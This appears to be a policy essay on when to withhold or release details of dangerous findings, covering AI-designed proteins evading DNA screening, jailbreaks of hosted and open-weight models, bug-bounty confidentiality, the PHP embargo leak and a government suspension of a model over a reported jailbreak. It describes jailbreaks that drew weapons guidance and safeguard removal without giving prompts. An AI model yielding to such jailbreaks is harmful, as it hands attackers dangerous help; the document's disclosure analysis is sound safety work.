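Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may not last. The patched software still checks for resemblance to known proteins, so it would stop working if AI could design dangerous proteins that resemble nothing on record. Current design tools appear largely unable to do that. In a separate laboratory study that used harmless proteins, the tools tested may not have been good enough to make a protein that both worked and escaped the patched software. The delay thus ended with better screening, but the patch will need replacing as design tools improve.

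The team still had to decide what to do with data and code that could help someone evade the software. Some of the people it consulted wanted to publish everything so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while some urged restraint. The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

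Nobody could set up this kind of arrangement in time for the bird flu papers. Under the 2007 guidance, the team chose to defer the main findings until the repair and to share the rest with a restricted audience. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. A qualified sceptic now has someone to ask for the data, which most outsiders in the type H case did not.

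The scheme provides for declassification "when risks subside". That wording is broad, because risks could subside for several reasons. Screening might improve so much that the old data no longer helps anyone evade it, or new design tools might produce better results without the data. The second would be bad news, but it would still remove most of the reason for secrecy.

### Flaws in weights that people have already downloaded

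An attacker can run their own copy of an open-weight model, so requests don't all have to pass through one company, as orders do with the DNA company. When a flaw in such a model has no feasible patch, Transluce can withhold the dangerous specifics under an exception that sets no release date. It may also warn companies that host the model, which can then screen requests or switch to a better version, but neither measure affects an attacker's own copy.

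Supporters of withholding such a detail argue that it gives society time to adapt, which is Toner's case for an adaptation buffer. If someone finds that an open-weight model will give serious help with a biological weapon, governments can use the delay to improve DNA screening, stock treatments and train hospitals to recognise the disease. If they do, the same help is less dangerous when the detail comes out. On this view, the release condition should describe the state of those defences and needn't mention the model.

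Biological design tools give this argument some support. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that users of the DNA model Evo have been able to undo one of its main safeguards after release. If safeguards inside the model are unreliable, defences elsewhere matter more. But CSIS also expects screening based on lists of known dangers to miss future AI-generated sequences that match nothing on the lists. Society may adapt more slowly than the danger grows, and an embargo does not make anyone start adapting.

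The main objection is that secrecy leaves the model's users unwarned. A clinic might run an open-weight model to answer patients' questions, and a flaw might make the model reveal one patient's records to another. The clinic can't patch the model, but if it knew about the flaw, it could disconnect the model from the records or choose a different one. A software vendor can often send its customers an update or at least an email, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach them.

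The disagreement depends largely on whether the attacker runs his own copy of the model. If he does, withholding a jailbreak may not hinder him much, since he can often download a version with weakened safeguards, as with GLM-5.3. Warning honest users wouldn't stop him either. Secrecy has little effect in this case unless the withheld detail includes the dangerous answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. The finder should redact such answers permanently.

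An attacker who targets somebody else's copy, such as the clinic's, can't alter its safeguards, so the detail is much more useful to him. The clinic also has the most to gain from a warning. The four levels of detail allow a compromise. The finder can immediately announce that the flaw exists and which versions it affects, and advise users on what to switch off, while withholding the general method and the working input. Any announcement gives attackers a hint, but the clinic has no other way of learning that it is in danger.

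A delay can also reduce attacks of this kind without a repair, because people gradually stop using old models. Suppose a published flaw would lead to 10 attacks a month at today's level of use, and use of the affected model halves every year. Publishing today would lead to about 173 attacks in total, publishing in a year to about 87, and publishing in two years to about 43. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Release could be tied to a measurable condition, such as use of the old version falling below a tenth of its peak, which would take a little over three years at this rate. This condition doesn't work for an attacker who runs his own copy, since he can keep it as long as he likes.

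### Telling a delay from a permanent secret

Nobody can hold a finder to a promise to publish "when it is safe", even if she means it. A delay should have a stated condition for release, a date on which someone will check whether that condition has been met, and a person or organisation responsible for both.

Suppose the company that made the Fizzomat 3 has closed, so nobody will ever repair the machines. The student seals the button sequence in an envelope and gives it to the town librarian. She writes on the front that the librarian should count the machines every June and may open the envelope when fewer than ten are still in use. The librarian can follow these instructions even if the student emigrates or loses interest. If the student had written only "not yet", the envelope would probably stay in a drawer until somebody threw it away.

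| Case | Named condition | Review date | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | None at first | None at first, though the board reconsidered after about three months | The board for its advice, the journals for publication |
| Type H gene sequence | An antitoxin | None announced | The Californian finders |
| Data on redesigned proteins | "When risks subside" | None in Microsoft's account | IBBIS or its successor |
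| Open-weight flaws under Transluce's exception | None | None | Transluce |

None of the four passes completely. The type H case comes close, but it shows why a condition for release also needs a review date. An effective antitoxin already existed, but no one was scheduled to check for one. If an independent laboratory had held the sequence and a sample, a review after six months might have found this out sooner. The IBBIS arrangement has the strongest steward, with funding and a succession plan, but it would be easier to judge if it specified what evidence would show that the risks had subsided.

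Other proposals cover parts of this test. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) recommends restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and having governments regularly reassess the restrictions, since open data has generally served science well. A RAND working paper offers scientists, funders and research managers a two-part assessment for deciding whether to publish hazardous biological findings, because many institutions lack a systematic way to decide. An institution that withholds something after such an assessment could record the condition and the review date at the same meeting, while the people present still remember their reasons.

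The test allows some details to stay secret permanently. Some instructions for making weapons will probably be dangerous for as long as people can be poisoned or infected, and a finder can say plainly that she has redacted them for good. Other scientists then know that they must repeat the work, apply for access or do without. If she vaguely promises to publish later, they may wait for data that will never arrive.

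If the review date passes and nobody acts, the details of a weapon should stay secret until someone decides to release them. Publication is a sensible default for an ordinary software flaw because it puts pressure on the vendor, but a missed email shouldn't release instructions for a weapon. The steward should still have to announce each extension and give a reason. If the reason is the same three times in a row and nobody is working on the condition for release, the steward should declare the redaction permanent.

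## Who decides when the details come out

Several parties have a claim on most dangerous findings, and they want the details released on different dates. If only one person had a claim, that person could set any terms for the release.

| Possible decider | What it knows best | What it gains from early release | What it gains from late release | Its power over the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | How the method works and how hard it was to find | Credit, and pressure for a fix | A reward, or the developer's goodwill | Can publish at any time, unless a contract forbids it |
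| Developer | Who uses the model, and what its logs show | A reputation for openness | Time for repairs, and no bad press | Can fix or retire a hosted model, and bind finders by contract |
| Maintainer | How long a repair will take and what it might break | Outside help, and users who hurry to update | Time, and fewer interruptions | Decides when to release the fix |
| Independent coordinator | Which other organisations the finding affects | A record of getting findings published | The continued trust of companies | Persuasion, and any deadline of its own |
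| Journal | What its reviewers think | A much-discussed paper | No blame for a disaster | Can refuse or hold a paper |
| Government | Secret intelligence about attackers | A warned public | A flaw its own spies can use | Law |

The finder and the developer often agree on a date. When they don't, the date depends on what happens by default. Project Zero's deadline favors the finder because the details come out even without an agreement. If a contract requires the developer's consent, the developer has the advantage, since the details stay secret until it agrees.

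### Finders and journals

People who find a flaw in someone else's model can't fix it themselves, so they have to get the developer's attention. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now called SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

Someone who finds a software flaw can give the vendor a deadline to fix it, and vendors take deadlines seriously because they know the finder may publish the details. A deadline puts little pressure on a company that ignores a weapons jailbreak, because the company can be fairly sure that a responsible finder won't post it. The finder could still publish the company's name, the date of her report and the fact that the model was still vulnerable. That would embarrass the company without revealing the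 method, though it would also tell attackers which model to try.

Finders gain credit from publishing, and some publish to retaliate or to force a quick repair. Testing for harmful answers may also break a developer's usage policy, which gives finders a reason to report anonymously or not at all. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only three accepted anonymous reports.

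A journal can ask experts whether the details are dangerous and hold a paper while they consider it, as *Science* and *Nature* did with the bird flu papers. But researchers often put AI papers online before any journal has seen them, so a journal's refusal to publish may come too late to keep the details secret.

### Developers and bug-bounty contracts

Only the developer of a hosted model can repair it, and the developer can also search its records for signs that somebody else has found the same jailbreak. The developer also has the most to lose from disclosure. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, has limited influence over them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute the severity of its findings, decide when to make repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

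OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither confidentiality duty has an end date, so participants can never publish the details unless the company agrees.

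Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. It pays no rewards, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

There are good reasons for confidentiality, some of which the critics accept. A jailbreak published before the fix could help someone get dangerous instructions from the model. Even after the fix, a small variation on the method may still work, and any instructions already obtained remain dangerous. Payment matters too. Anthropic has argued that a finder with no well-paid legitimate buyer may sell to criminals, and a company that pays for a weapons jailbreak wants to be sure the finder won't publish it a month later.

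Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the agreements go beyond this and do more for companies' reputations than for the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and wonders why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some capable testers may refuse to take part. Governments can't see how often jailbreaks succeed or how long fixes take, and a participant may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

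The reasons for confidentiality apply mainly to complete prompts and dangerous answers. They are much weaker for a statement that a model had a serious jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would similarly keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for warning governments and other developers.

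They think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because the company was under pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5. A better reason may also be that nobody can patch a toxin the way they can patch software. That would justify a longer embargo for biology, but not a ban on disclosing that a jailbreak existed once it has been repaired.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not let participants in their weapons bounties decide when to publish. The companies have more freedom when they find flaws themselves, under Anthropic's deadlines and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

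Most companies offer finders no such terms. Of the 264 sellers of AI products that Piao and colleagues examined, 46 say which AI flaws they accept reports of, 115 never mention AI flaws, and 103 reject reports of them or have no channel for reports. OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks out of its policy on CVE numbers, the public catalogue numbers for software flaws, and directs finders to separate channels, so a repaired jailbreak may leave no public record.

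### Maintainers and the PHP flaws

In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation reassures maintainers who have just received a report that they "get to decide what to do next". The Foundation supports PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, and was already handling a very serious report of its own at the time.

PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), but they hadn't seen how anyone could exploit it and had argued over how to repair it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. At its request, the security company Calif began searching PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August a Calif researcher found a flaw that attackers could use.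 The fix was planned for release on 22 October, 72 days after that discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Another company, Wiz, found the flaws independently in the meantime.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage plan OpenAI developed from this experience for critical flaws in widely used software.

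1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it, partly by asking AI models to find ways round it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
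5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the fix.

An organisation's claim to early access depends on whom it protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep the details secret. Maintainers have the final say. The group would reconsider the date if attackers used the flaw, the details leaked, a public patch revealed them, or slow repairs put users at greater risk. The plan sets no fixed limit on the delay, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long it should be.

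The PHP release shows that whoever has the final say over timing may be unable to enforce it. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread online, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Then Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that packages software and had received the fix in advance, published versions containing it, more than six hours early. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix before most users could install it.

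One of the first people to leak the news was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn others. There was an embargo, but Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that his contact had told him there was none, and that her own contact had told her the same. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the company's early release, saying he had consulted several researchers first and had made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. By then a researcher had also posted what he claimed were full details and two exploits, though iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) could not confirm that the exploits worked.

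PHP's maintainers had at least prepared for a leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* quotes their warning that they might release the fix sooner if details became public or attacks began. About three weeks after the release, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. But these flaws turned out to be hard to exploit on real websites, and a similar leak about an easier flaw could do far more damage.

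The case is also a reason not to let maintainers decide alone. They knew how hard the repair would be, but they underestimated the danger for two years, until outsiders with better tools changed their minds. A finder who demonstrates an exploit gives maintainers information about the danger that a policy cannot provide.

### The Claude Fable 5 affair

Governments can overrule everyone else, as the US government did in June 2026 over a jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

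Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Hayum writes for CNAS that the Commerce Department intervened after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, from both models. It was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive.

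Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he logged the first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

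The administration then stressed that the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled models for findings like this.

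On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

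During those 19 days, outsiders couldn't judge who was right. They hadn't seen the prompts or the answers, so they couldn't tell whether weaker models would give the same answers, or whether the technique worked on more dangerous tasks. They also couldn't be sure how many jailbreaks there were. Hayum mentions reports from Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one.

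Anthropic gave a fuller account when it restored the models. The technique had found several flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned the exploit.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran them to check an accusation against its own product. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI agreed that its old and new safeguards were very strong, but that doesn't show how serious the jailbreak was. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show this either, because officials may have come to accept Anthropic's view of the jailbreak, or they may have thought it serious until the new classifier blocked it.

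An independent tester could have run the method privately on Fable 5 and several weaker models, then announced only whether Fable 5 did anything the others couldn't. The embargo was reasonable, but no neutral body was responsible for reviewing the details on the public's behalf.

### A scale for arguing about severity

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments could describe the next jailbreak in the same terms. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score depends on four things:

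- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however well known or easy to use it is. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably get this rating. If the government had shown that other models couldn't find the same flaws, the rating could have been several steps higher. Testing other models would therefore have resolved most of the dispute, but the scale doesn't settle who should run that test.

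Anthropic gives confidential techniques a zero on the last of the four measures, so developers have an incentive to lower the score by persuading finders to sign confidentiality agreements. The zero makes sense while the technique stays secret, but it ignores the risk that someone else will soon find the same method. The draft allows assessors to raise a rating above the calculated one, for instance when no fix is near, but not to lower it. An independent assessor could therefore raise the rating for a jailbreak that looks easy to rediscover.

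### Legal rules in China, the EU and the United States

A law could settle a stalemate, but the main legal rules on timing bind different people. China's are the strictest for finders. Under the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Article 9 forbids finders to publish the flaw before the company offers a fix. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must consult the company and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case before publication. Finders also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, which seems to rule out asking a foreign coordinator for help.

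From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. The national computer security team that receives the notification must pass it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

Article 16 lets that team delay passing on the notification in exceptional circumstances, particularly at the manufacturer's request. The team needs justified cybersecurity grounds, such as a coordinated disclosure already under way, and may wait only as long as strictly necessary. It also has to tell the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, why it is waiting and when it expects to pass the notification on. In the most sensitive cases, such as a flaw that would pose an imminent high risk if the notification spread further,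 ENISA receives only general information at first.

These grounds apply only to delays in sharing information between authorities. From December 2027, Annex I separately requires manufacturers to publish information about flaws they have fixed. If publishing sooner would do more harm than good, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix.

The US rule concerns flaws that the government finds or acquires. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, which the White House published in 2017, a board from several agencies weighs the benefit of telling the vendor against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations. If the board votes to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such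 flaws to gather intelligence, provides the secretariat. Confidentiality agreements with private or foreign partners can also restrict what the government discloses, and may rule out disclosure before the board considers a flaw.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor never fixes it. In China, she would have to go through the ministries before publishing. The EU Act sets no publication date for her, and the US process applies only to government agencies. Lawmakers and officials wrote all three sets of rules with software in mind, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability under any of them.

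The review of secret flaws is the most useful model for an AI finding that nobody can fix, because it makes officials reconsider each year whether to keep a flaw secret. Its weakness is that officials who want to keep using a flaw help decide whether to reveal it.

### Three proposals for a neutral body

An independent coordinator gains little from releasing details early or late. IBBIS, which holds the withheld data on redesigned proteins, would have no product of its own to protect if it refused a sceptic's request for the data. But it has the data only because the researchers chose to hand it over, and any coordinator without legal powers depends on similar goodwill.

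Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to act as a clearing house for jailbreaks and warn affected developers. It would check submitters' identities, grade their reports against a common standard, and tell the relevant government bodies at the same time as the developers. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received and how long they took to fix.

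Hayum's proposal for CNAS would have government decide when details are released. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent process for individual jailbreaks, in which they would reproduce each one, try it and its variants on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise public disclosure. Hayum would judge severity partly by whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale doesn't make this distinction directly.

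FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, already exists in an early form. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The finder fills in one form with six required fields, and can then send the report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC, or download it and send it herself. Staff from CERT helped write the paper about the tool.

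| Proposal | Conflict of interest | Speed | Secrecy | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | Moderate, because developers would pay for the rewards | Quick to warn everyone, once someone has graded the report | Vetted submitters, but many recipients | None over a developer that stays out |
| CAISI and the NSA | High, because the NSA may want to use what it learns | Potentially quick, with enough staff | Strong against leaks, but the public may learn little | Strong over American developers |
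| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Low | Quick to submit, with no promise of a fix | Depends on whom the finder includes | None |

These ratings are judgements, since neither of the first two bodies exists and FLARE-AI is new. The clearing house's conflict of interest seems manageable. If developers paid a fixed annual fee and had no say over individual grades, they would gain little by pressing for a low grade. The NSA's conflict is harder to remove, since a jailbreak that makes a foreign company's model reveal its users' secrets could be valuable to an intelligence agency. CAISI could handle intake and assess severity on its own, and ask the NSA for technical help only when necessary.

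A government body could probably have shortened the Fable 5 dispute, because both sides would have known who would test the claim. But the government was also a party to it. An official who has just forced a company to withdraw a model may not want to announce that the jailbreak was trivial, so CAISI would need to publish its findings even when they embarrassed the Commerce Department.

FLARE-AI does well at a smaller problem, which is the work of filing a report. The longest form among the 12 reporting systems surveyed had 53 fields, and a finder whose jailbreak affected three companies might have had to fill in three different forms. But a quicker form doesn't make developers reply. SpaceXAI could ignore a FLARE-AI report, as it ignored Barton-Cooper's email, unless a regulator required an answer.

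### When the parties disagree

Finders and developers disagree about several questions that have to be settled in different ways. They can test whether a jailbreak still works and whether it gives more help than existing models do. An expert in the relevant attack has to judge whether that help is serious, and how much risk the public should accept is a political question. In the Fable 5 affair, the sides argued about all of these questions at once.

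Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers who grade reports themselves should let a finder appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish the number of such decisions. The developer would stay in charge, but outsiders could see if it persistently underrated reports. Appeals would help most with disputes over severity, since a developer could accept the expert's grade and still refuse to agree on a date for releasing the details.

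The parties therefore also need a default date, ideally one they choose before anyone knows which side it will favour. If a developer can fix the jailbreak, it seems right to publish the general method after a set period, because keeping it secret by default would reward delay. If the jailbreak gets a model to give weapons information, the method and the model's answers should stay secret until an independent reviewer agrees to release them, but the jailbreak's existence and the developer's record on fixing it should still come out on the set date. The developer then can't keep everything quiet by refusing to talk, and the finder doesn't have to threaten to publish details she would never release.

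When a jailbreak affects several developers, no developer should be able to block publication by being slow, or publish alone because it finished first. As Chainguard's early release shows, a company that has finished its own fix is tempted to release it immediately, because doing so protects its customers while the risk falls on other companies' customers. Developers could agree in advance that anyone with a working fix may install it quietly, but that nobody will describe the jailbreak before a shared publication date.

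This should be easier for hosted models than it was for PHP. A developer can change its classifier without giving customers a copy to study, so attackers learn much less from one company's repair than from a published patch. They may still notice that a method has stopped working on one model and try it on the others, which is a reason to keep the time between the first and last repairs short.

A coordinator with no legal powers can punish a company that breaks the agreement by excluding it from the next early warning, but this also leaves the company's users without a fix the next time a jailbreak affects every model.
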